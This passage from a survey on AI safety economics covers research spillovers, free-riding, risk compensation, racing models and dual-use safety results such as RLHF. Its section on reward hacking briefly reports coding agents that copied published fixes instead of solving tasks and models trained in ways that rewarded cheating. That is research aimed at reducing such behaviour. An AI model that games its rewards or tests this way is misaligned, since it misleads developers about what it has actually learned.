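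There are good reasons to doubt that crowding out is so complete in practice. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, objects that this kind of model fits charity badly because it predicts that the fraction of people who give will shrink towards zero as the population grows. He concludes that a realistic model has to include other motives for giving. The prediction about large groups hardly applies to the few frontier developers, but the point about motives does. A developer may do safety research to attract staff, satisfy its founders or gain a reputation, and a rival's paper serves none of those purposes. A developer that has promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety also cannot easily free-ride.

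Developers also know little about each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg study contributors who keep such information private, and find that crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. The complete crowding out in the simple model is therefore a risk, but not a reliable forecast. To test for it, researchers would need to know what developers spend on safety before and after a rival releases useful safety research.

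### Doing research in order to learn

We have assumed so far that a developer can use its rivals' results without doing any research itself. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms also do research so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Spillovers therefore give a firm a reason to do more research as well as a reason to do less, and Cohen and Levinthal show that an industry with spillovers may do more research than it would without them.

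The model can include this absorptive capacity by letting the spillover rate depend on a developer's own research. Suppose the rate is *s*/(1 + *s*). A developer that does no safety research can then use nothing its rivals release, and one that does a single unit can use half. An extra unit of research adds to the developer's own knowledge and also lets it use more of everyone else's. If each developer counts only its own system, the remaining hazard becomes

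*c* / (1 + (rise in the spillover rate from one more unit) × (rivals' total research)).

In equilibrium, each developer does 1.43 units of safety research, the spillover rate is 0.59 and the hazard is 0.067. If the spillover rate were fixed at 0.59 regardless of what a developer did, each would do 1.24 units and the hazard would be 0.10. Free-riding no longer cancels the whole gain, although each developer still does much less than the 2.71 units it would do with no spillovers.

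In this version, spillovers increase research only when developers would otherwise do little of it. At a unit cost of 1 instead of 0.1, each developer does 0.41 units of research without spillovers and 0.47 with them. A developer that does little research can learn much more from its rivals by doing slightly more, whereas one that does a lot can already use most of what they publish and gains little by adding to it. Automation makes research cheaper and more plentiful, so it should make spillovers less likely to increase research.

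Cohen and Levinthal's later study, *Absorptive Capacity*, provides suggestive evidence from other industries. It used survey results and US Federal Trade Commission data on firms' sales and research spending. In two groups of industries, spillovers were associated with more research. Cohen and Levinthal warn that this was not a direct test of their model, but conclude that the incentive to learn may sometimes outweigh the incentive to free-ride.

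Aghion and Jaravel write in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even when spillovers increase research, firms may still do less than would be best for society. They also write that organisations that are far behind may not respond to spillovers. If their absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may give them no more reason to build that capacity, and they fall further behind. Aghion and Jaravel are describing countries, but an AI developer without a safety team could be in the same position. However much its rivals published, it would have nobody to judge the methods or adapt them to its own models, and its system could be the one that causes a catastrophe.

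AI agents might instead do the work of reading a rival's paper, adapting the method and testing it. A developer with three safety researchers could then learn almost as much as one with three hundred. That would help the developers that are furthest behind, but developers would no longer need to do their own research to learn from their rivals', and free-riding would return in full. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that agents can't yet do this work in every case.

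### Waiting for a rival to go first

The model also assumes that research comes in small units, but some projects need a large investment before they produce anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers, combined with fixed upfront costs, are probably causing an undersupply of exploratory safety research.

Suppose a project costs 0.12 and would lower each developer's hazard by 0.05. It is worth 0.15 to three developers together, but none would pay for it alone. If automation cuts the cost to 0.04, any one of them would rather pay than go without. But each would prefer that a rival pay, so they may all wait.

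Developers can also wait for a rival to take a risk. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market late knows more about its customers and how regulators will behave. It may also find out whether the technology is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it for one period first.

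In their model, a firm with a safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the market to itself. If both firms are in the market, they share it. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and the firm must pay for part of the harm. Releasing a system reveals for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more damage. Private testing catches an unsafe system only some of the time. A firm that waits also learns from its rival's release, and the more similar the two systems are, the more it learns about its own. But a firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market.

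Here is an example using their formulas. The two systems are alike, so both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A catastrophe costs a firm with the whole market 1. Tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 55 percent of the market. The expected profits are:

| | Firm that releases now | Firm that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rival releases now | 0.10 | 0.18 |
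| Rival waits | 0.02 | 0.092 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because otherwise it pays for an experiment whose result the rival gets free. Both therefore wait and earn 0.092 each, although they would have earned 0.10 each by releasing together.

A large advantage for the first firm reverses this. If the first firm to release keeps 90 percent of the market and tests catch 90 percent of unsafe systems, each firm does better by releasing immediately, and both earn 0.10 instead of the 0.14 they would earn if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They also find cases where either outcome is possible, and a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to.

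Firms can have a reason to wait even when their systems are unrelated and neither can learn from the other. If the first firm's system turns out to be unsafe, that firm has to leave the market, and the firm that waited gets all of it.

Too much waiting hurts the firms but may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do enormous harm and the two periods matter about equally, it is best for nobody to release in the first period. A developer that free-rides on a rival's research does less safety research of its own, whereas free-riding on a rival's experience makes it more cautious about releasing.

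Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety research and suggest adding it in future work, but their model gives some idea of what shared results might do. If developers share better tests, waiting becomes more attractive. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 90 percent in the first example increases the profit from waiting together to 0.14, well above the 0.10 from releasing together. If they share methods that make their systems more alike, each can learn more from the other's release. But when the first firm has a large advantage, greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so a firm gains more by releasing before a safe competitor.

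All of this learning depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system. Choi and colleagues note that if it cannot, the information from an early release is worthless to the firm that released the system. A rival that survived the failure could still learn from it. Developers can therefore wait and learn from each other's scandals and near misses, but not from a catastrophe that destroys them all.

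## What happens to risk when the alignment tax falls for every developer

A developer that receives a better safety method may speed up. It can use the method to build the same system with less danger, or it can accept the same level of danger as before and build a more powerful system or build sooner. The model of shared research omitted this response because it held speed fixed.

### One developer's tax and the field's tax

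When the alignment tax falls for only one developer, that developer gains on its rivals. Suppose two developers' models both score 76 after safety training. If one developer finds an equally protective method that leaves the score at 79 and keeps it secret, it leads by three points. If it publishes the method and the rival adopts it, both models score 79, so customers get better models but neither developer is ahead.

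In Gan's race model, a developer's odds of winning depend only on how many months it arrives ahead of or behind its rivals, so a shared result that saves every developer a month changes nobody's odds. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so equal percentage gains don't change the odds either. If developers with 60 and 40 units both improve by 10 percent, they have 66 and 44, and the leader's chance of winning is still 60 percent. Equal gains in units would help the laggard. If both developers added 10 units, the leader's chance would fall to 58 percent.

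When the alignment tax falls equally for every developer, their relative positions stay the same, but each has less to gain by skipping safety work. In Gan's calibration, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If three equal developers faced a safety measure that takes four months, one that skipped it would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent. If a shared result cut the delay to one month, skipping the measure would raise that chance only to 35 percent. This weaker incentive to skip safety work is the main argument that a lower tax for everyone makes the field safer.

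The argument works best for safety measures that developers either take or skip. But developers can also adjust risk by degrees, for example by testing for fewer weeks or giving agents wider permissions. A better safety method then gives them more performance for each unit of risk, so they may decide to take more risk.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each step less dangerous. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples, and notes that the response usually reduces the benefit of a safety device without eliminating it. Competition can make the response larger, because a developer that accepts more risk may also beat its rivals. A lack of regulation, or harm that falls mostly on other people, can also make it larger.

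Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper. Its curve shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Developers then move along the new curve towards higher performance and lower safety. Modeling Cooperation describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many systems safe at low cost and every company and government knows about it, but a few years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

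A very simple race, with invented numbers, shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two developers each choose a level of performance *p*, and every unit of performance adds *k* to the risk that the developer's system causes a disaster. The chance of winning is a developer's share of total performance. Only the winner deploys its system, and a developer gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster. Each therefore maximises

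[*p* / (*p* + rival's *p*)] × (1 − *k* × *p*).

When the developers are level, raising *p* by 1 percent raises the chance of winning by half a percent and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by *kp*/(1 − *kp*) percent. The two effects balance when *kp* is one-third, whatever the value of *k*.

If *k* is 1/30, each developer chooses 10 units of performance and a 33 percent risk. After a shared breakthrough halves *k*, each chooses 20 units and the risk is still 33 percent. Only relative performance matters in this race, so doubling the performance both developers can reach at a given risk doesn't change how much risk they choose.

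If one developer kept the breakthrough to itself, the overall risk would fall slightly, to 32 percent. That developer would win 60 percent of the time, and its lead would let it keep its risk to 28 percent, while its rival would take more risk to keep up. Modeling Cooperation similarly lists helping only the leader as one way safety research can reduce risk. The difference is about one percentage point, which is a weak argument for secrecy, but it shows that lowering everyone's tax can reduce risk less than lowering one developer's.

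### When developers cannot go any faster

A developer may already be building the most capable system it can, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. A developer at this boundary can use a safety improvement only to become safer.

Suppose that no developer in the simple race can exceed 15 units of performance. Cutting *k* from 1/30 to 1/40 raises performance from 10 units to 13.3 and leaves the risk at 33 percent. Cutting it to 1/60 brings both developers to the limit, and the risk falls to 25 percent. A breakthrough therefore lowers the risk only if it is large enough that the developers reach the limit before their added performance cancels out the safety gain.

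Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety improvements may be most useful when developers care little about safety, since careless developers are more likely to be at the limit already. It acknowledges that a safety result might also help researchers push the limit outwards and so bring back some risk compensation. In AI the limit moves anyway as developers buy more chips, so it may not hold back risk compensation for long.

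Some safety results reduce a danger that does not grow with performance. If each system in the simple race also carried a fixed 15 percent risk, the total risk in equilibrium would be 43 percent. A shared result that removed the fixed risk would lower the total to 33 percent. Developers would take a little more risk elsewhere, but ten points of the fifteen-point reduction would remain. Modeling Cooperation includes such results among its exceptions, along with helping a lagging developer when the leader is at the performance limit and cannot speed up in response.

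### Can a safety breakthrough raise risk?

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, total risk can rise after a breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula describes how performance affects who wins the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the possibility more weight. It models states that can deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

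A reversal could happen as follows. Two states each choose between a cautious system with a 5 percent risk of disaster and a powerful one with a 50 percent risk. A state with the powerful system beats a cautious rival 70 percent of the time, and states with the same type of system are equally likely to win. At first both stay cautious, and each has a 47.5 percent chance of winning without a disaster. If one state switched to the powerful system, its chance would fall to 35 percent.

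Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 20 percent. A state that switches alone now has a 56 percent chance of a safe win, so both switch. Neither would have used the system without this partial fix, which therefore raises the risk of disaster from 5 to 20 percent and lowers each state's chance of a safe win to 40 percent. If the researchers had cut the system's risk to 4 percent, both states would still have switched, but the world would have been slightly safer.

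### Safety knowledge in Gan's takeoff model

In all these examples, developers choose once. Gan instead follows the race month by month until AI surpasses human scientists. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. At the starting point, developers put 50 percent of it into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

The hazard in any month is

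(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−*S*).

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. When 5 percent of computing power goes to safety, *S* grows by about one unit a year.

A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the state hazard. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Racing developers settle at the speed where

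value of a month = *n* × *r* + *κ* × (*n* − 1) × *π*.

Here *n* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, measures how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake.

The discount rate is multiplied by *n* because each developer bears only one *n*th of the hazard it adds, so a month of delay has to reduce the total hazard by *n* times as much before waiting is worthwhile. The other term reflects competition, since a developer that waits alone loses ground to its *n* − 1 rivals. With three developers, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the developers wait together and count the whole hazard, so a month of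 delay only has to reduce the hazard by 0.25 percent.

### The safety-yield experiment

Gan next raises the safety yield, the knowledge that a month of safety research adds, for all three developers. Sharing results would have much the same effect. The developers all do the same fixed amount of safety research, so a spillover rate of *θ* would multiply the growth of each one's effective safety knowledge by 1 + 2*θ*. On that reading, a yield 1.25 times the original corresponds to a spillover rate of 0.125.

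| Safety yield | Equivalent *θ* | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share after developers respond | Risk after developers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

At 1.25 times the yield, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the developers kept their old speed. Instead they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. At double the yield, developers are already putting all their computing power except the 5 percent for safety into capability research, so they cannot go faster, as at the performance boundary.

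Developers speed up because a higher yield has two opposite effects on the value of waiting. Each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but less hazard remains. For racing developers, the two effects roughly balance at the original yield, and the second is stronger at higher yields. At the old speed, a month of delay is then worth less than 8.3 percent, so developers go faster until it is worth that much again.

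Developers under a common rule would speed up too. At 1.25 times the yield, they raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and their risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Some risk compensation is therefore a reasonable use of safer technology, since it brings the benefits of AI sooner. The problem with the racing developers is their initial level of risk, which was far too high.

Less productive safety research does not make developers more careful. At three-quarters of the original yield, waiting would bring them too little protection, so they again put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk reaches 89 percent. Of the yields Gan tests, the original one produces the slowest race.

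Using more computing power for safety has a similar effect to a higher yield. If a rule made every developer use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the developers would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers.

All of these figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent risk and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses *κ* so that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, which makes the starting speed an assumption. If the race at that speed took less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* would produce it. The experiment is better evidence that developers would give back part of a shared safety gain than of how much they would give back.

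### A safety threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. Their two firms choose speeds between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits only when the more advanced firm is past the threshold.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving forward with the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, there are three possibilities:

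- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- When *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by holding back while its rival races. Both limits shrink as safety research gets faster, because pacing is then almost as fast as racing.

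For example, let *α* be 2, *β* be 1 and *λ* be 0.4. If safety advances at 0.5 of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At 0.7 of full speed, the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, and the firms may either race or pace. At 0.85, the limits are 0.15 and 0.3, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the leading firm moves away from the threshold more slowly. This could encourage firms to race, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller sacrifice that pacing requires matters at least as much, provided that the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate with distance from the threshold.

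But faster safety progress does not guarantee that the firms will pace. Where pacing and racing are both equilibria, the firms generally prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one numerical example with a rival that will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout.

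If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed. A racing firm then stays so close to the threshold that it takes hardly any risk for a long time.

Whether the firms race also depends on where they start. When the leading firm is far above the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even if they would have paced from a safer position. A large shared breakthrough that moved the threshold most of the way to the leader could therefore lead the firms to pause.

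Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because one firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough.

### Why better safety speeds up one race and slows another

The two models differ most in whether developers can stop at a point with no hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no hazard at the threshold, and faster safety research lets them grow more quickly without taking any risk. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the hazard but never removes it. As safety knowledge improves, waiting longer reduces the hazard by less, so developers wait less.

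The two models also differ in whether developers can respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back as long as the rival does, and race if it breaks away. In Gan's, each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't make its restraint conditional on a rival's.

The effect on risk also depends on how the firms profit. In the simple two-developer race, only relative performance counts, so a safe improvement that both share benefits neither. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more when they advance together, so they can gain from a faster safe pace.

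Most current automated safety results look more like gradual reductions in hazard than a threshold, so Gan's assumption is more realistic on this point. The methods Chen and colleagues' agents found made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. A reliable test that rivals and regulators accepted as proof that a system was safe enough could create something closer to a threshold. Sharing such a test might slow a race that sharing another training method would speed up.

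Neither model fits what real developers can observe. Developers can see and respond to their rivals' released AI systems, which Gan's developers cannot do, but they know much less about their rivals' internal systems. There are also more than two developers, so mutual restraint is probably harder than Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest.

### When developers also choose how much to spend on safety

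In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A high safety tax means that a more capable system needs more safety spending to be as safe as a less capable one.

In an example using their formulas, two equal developers compete for a prize, and a disaster would cost each of them as much as the prize is worth. Each developer's performance is the square root of its performance spending, and its odds of not causing a disaster are 10 × √(safety spending / performance spending). In equilibrium, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 16.7 percent.

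If a shared result doubled both developers' odds at any given level of spending, and they spent as before, the chance of disaster would fall to 8.9 percent. Instead, each cuts its safety spending by about a quarter and raises its performance spending by 40 percent, so the chance falls only to 11.9 percent. These changes in spending cancel nearly two-fifths of the reduction in risk, but the developers are still safer than before and expect to earn more.

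When the safety tax falls, cheaper computing power can go from making equal developers more dangerous to making them safer. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If the tax is high, with the odds of avoiding disaster falling by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in performance, doubling the computing power used for both multiplies those odds by 0.84. If shared results lower the tax to 0.5 percent, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19.

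A shared method also frees money and chips that developers were using for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed. They find that when every firm has more resources, one of them is always likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. But whether the extra resources raise or lower risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, one of the researchers, explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

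When there are few competitors, extra resources can improve safety because a firm can fund more safety work as well as more capability research. If a shared safety method works like extra resources, it may do more good among two or three developers than in a crowded field. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not study shared methods, and a method lowers the cost of safety, which extra cash does not.

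### What these models leave out about free-riding

Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's can show free-riding, because the developers in them do not choose how much safety research to do. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, developers choose how safe to make their systems, but the breakthrough arrives from outside, so no developer decides whether to fund it. Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model do choose their safety spending, but each one's safety depends only on its own spending. They therefore cannot rely on a rival's future research, and they cut spending in the example because safety has become cheaper to produce.

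The model that held speed fixed has the opposite gap. Its developers can free-ride but cannot speed up, while real developers could do both.

Gan's formula for safety learning gives an idea of how much free-riding could add to risk. At the starting point, half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Suppose shared results raise the yield by a quarter, and developers respond by cutting that share from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. The two changes cancel exactly, so safety knowledge grows no faster than before and the risk returns to 75 percent.

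Letting the developers in Gan's model choose their safety effort would not show whether they would make such a cut. They earn nothing from serving customers in the model, so they would move the computing power used for customers into safety research. To study free-riding and speed together, the model would need to include the customer income developers give up when they use chips for safety.

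## When shared safety results also help rivals' capabilities

In the models so far, safety knowledge and capability knowledge are separate, so a developer that publishes a safety result helps its rivals only with safety. But many real safety results are dual-use, meaning they also improve capability. Sharing one can make a rival's system both safer and more competitive.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

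The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Safety researchers wanted the method because it can teach goals that are hard to write down. That also made it useful for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

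In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argues that RLHF added little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expects accidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

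A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. A defender of the research replied that $10 billion would be only 2 to 5 percent of a year's investment in AI, and estimated that OpenAI would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by only one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the extra investment would do three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI.

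OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparing the two gives a rough test of how much RLHF improves capabilities, but commenters disagreed about how much better text-davinci-003 was, and OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

They also disagreed about whether another team would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons. If so, the safety researchers only made it arrive sooner, but that still matters. The harm from sharing a dual-use result depends on how much sooner it advances capabilities, and the benefit is the safety knowledge it adds.

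The calibration of Gan's takeoff model allows a rough comparison between the safety benefit of a shared result and the risk from speeding up rivals. At the racing developers' speed, arriving a month sooner adds about 0.083 to a total hazard of 1.39. A result that gave every developer 0.1 units of safety knowledge at the start, equal to about five weeks of safety research, would lower the hazard by about 0.13. If developers kept their research shares fixed, sharing the result would reduce risk unless it brought their arrival forward by more than about a month and a half. This doesn't settle the dispute about RLHF, because ChatGPT came out before the period that Gan models.

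*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) derives a similar limit on how much alignment research can leak into capabilities before it becomes too dangerous. The limit is looser when dangerous systems are further away and tighter when more safety work remains.

### Methods against reward hacking

A more recent example is research on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. Reward hacking was one of the ten alignment failures in Chen and colleagues' study. The British government's AI Security Institute also helped fund *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a paper on steering a coding model away from cheating.

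Companies have a commercial reason to work on the same problem, because a model that cheats in training may not learn the intended skill. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that looked up published fixes instead of working out their own. Xiaomi removed leftover solutions from the training environments and restricted network access, then had another agent search for loopholes until that agent could find no more. During training, a grader cancelled the reward for confirmed cheating, and confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts.

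Xiaomi also trained a smaller model on coding tasks with and without the grader. The pass rate kept improving through 52 training steps with the grader. Without it, attempts grew so long that many hit the length limit, and the improvement was hard to sustain. The grader also favoured better-written solutions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from penalising cheating.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar benefit in some of its tests. The researchers trained models in a way that rewarded cheating, then mixed in training based on a written constitution. This raised one model's score on genuine coding tasks from 66 to 82 percent, and another's on a different benchmark from 49 to 57 percent. Mixing in ordinary chat did not raise the scores.

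Rivals have a strong reason to adopt a safety method with a negative alignment tax, meaning one that also improves a model's performance, but that improvement helps them compete.

The software that agents use for safety research can be dual-use as well. Anthropic's search environment lets agents improve a model's score on benchmarks such as honesty tests, which a rival could replace with programming tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. Shared research software could therefore help capabilities more than safety, although a frontier developer probably has similar software already.

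### Which results are safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety work by whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. The Oxford-led team judges protocols and verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware) easier to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure. The table summarises their reasons, and the order within each pair is inferred from them.

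| Area | Capability content | Other risks of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Very low, because they mostly record what everyone knows | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Verification | Low, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Inspectors may see secret hardware, and a rival may hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
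| Evaluations | Low for most tests, higher for techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills may reveal secrets, and joint testing may expose the models |
| Infrastructure | Higher, because the same software and chips can serve capability research | A partner may misuse the chips or tamper with the software |

Evaluators tell a model to "think step by step" to find out what it can do, but this instruction also improves the model's performance on many tasks. A test for a dangerous skill can likewise help a developer that wants its model to have that skill.

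States have also shared safety results that, like Volvo's seat belt, were easy to separate from the rest of a technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues rank the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and greater benefits may come with greater risks. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to share partly because a rival learns so little from it. A reliable test may be much more useful to a rival's agents, but it falls in one of the riskier areas.

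The four areas also leave out training methods, which were the main output of Chen and colleagues' agents. These methods probably vary a great deal in how much they improve capabilities. Methods that reduce reward hacking or invented facts would rank high because they make a product better at its job. A method that reduces power seeking would rank lower if it did little for ordinary tasks.

### What happens if everyone publishes capability findings

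Capability spillovers can also reduce risk. Gan proves in Proposition 3 that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, self-interest would lead them all to the pace they would choose together.

In an ordinary race between *n* developers, a developer that speeds up improves its odds of winning and bears only 1/*n* of the hazard it adds. Immediate publication removes both advantages. All the developers then work from a single frontier, which advances at a speed set by their average research effort. If one developer does more research, they all finish sooner, so its chance of winning stays at 1/*n*.

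Its extra research also moves the common frontier by only one *n*th as much as it would have moved a private one. The change in its payoff is therefore

(1/*n*) × (gain from everyone arriving sooner − hazard added to the whole industry).

The factor 1/*n* applies equally to the gain and the hazard, so it doesn't affect where they balance. Each developer stops speeding up at the same point as it would under a common rule.

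Removing the contest but leaving each developer with its own frontier would achieve most of this. In Gan's calibration, developers would then accept a month of delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.75 percent, rather than 8.3 percent. They put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent. Full publication lowers that risk to 6 percent, the same as under a common rule.

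The model has no separate term for the resources developers use on research. If it did, each developer would be tempted to rely on its rivals' capability research instead of doing its own, and they would all go even more slowly.

The result depends on developers publishing everything immediately. If they publish late, some of the competition returns. In Gan's contest, a developer that arrives three months before two equal rivals wins 39 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. Three months is roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so developers still gain from being first even when results spread fairly quickly.

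Developers could also publish most of their findings and keep the most valuable ones private, which would give them a reason to speed up again. Published findings would reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. A foreign developer that published nothing could use everyone else's work and still try to get ahead. Limiting publication to domestic developers would require controls on foreign access, which distillation makes harder to enforce.

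Sharing one dual-use result differs greatly from what Gan describes, because every other finding stays private. It may even make the race more dangerous, because in the model Bova and colleagues use, the leader becomes less careful as the second team catches up.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

A leader might also share capability knowledge on condition that a rival stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, models two states competing to build transformative AI, which would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage.

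In each period, a state can pay for research that may produce an ordinary discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might turn out to be the breakthrough. The leader can share discoveries it has already tested, so the laggard can use them without risking an accident.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the bargain, they stop cooperating for good and the race resumes.

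The leader can then be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents. In one of the paper's examples, each state's research adds 0.25 per period to both its own and its rival's expected accident losses. Each state's expected loss is therefore 0.5 when both do research and 0.25 when only the leader does.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a bargain depends partly on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a large enough gap between the two developers prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up without one. If it is very high, no gap prevents a race. If it is intermediate and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, preventing a race sometimes requires a moderate gap, because a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win and a leader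 that is far ahead sees no need to share.

In the same example, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader does not share. Lower stakes can also rule out cooperation. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader prefers not to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

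Sharing discoveries can persuade a laggard to stop racing when cash payments would not. If the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that expects this will not agree in the first place. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

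The main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states had insisted on these terms, and some were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers. But civilian nuclear knowledge can also be used to develop weapons, and some studies have found that states that receive technical help are more likely to pursue them. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

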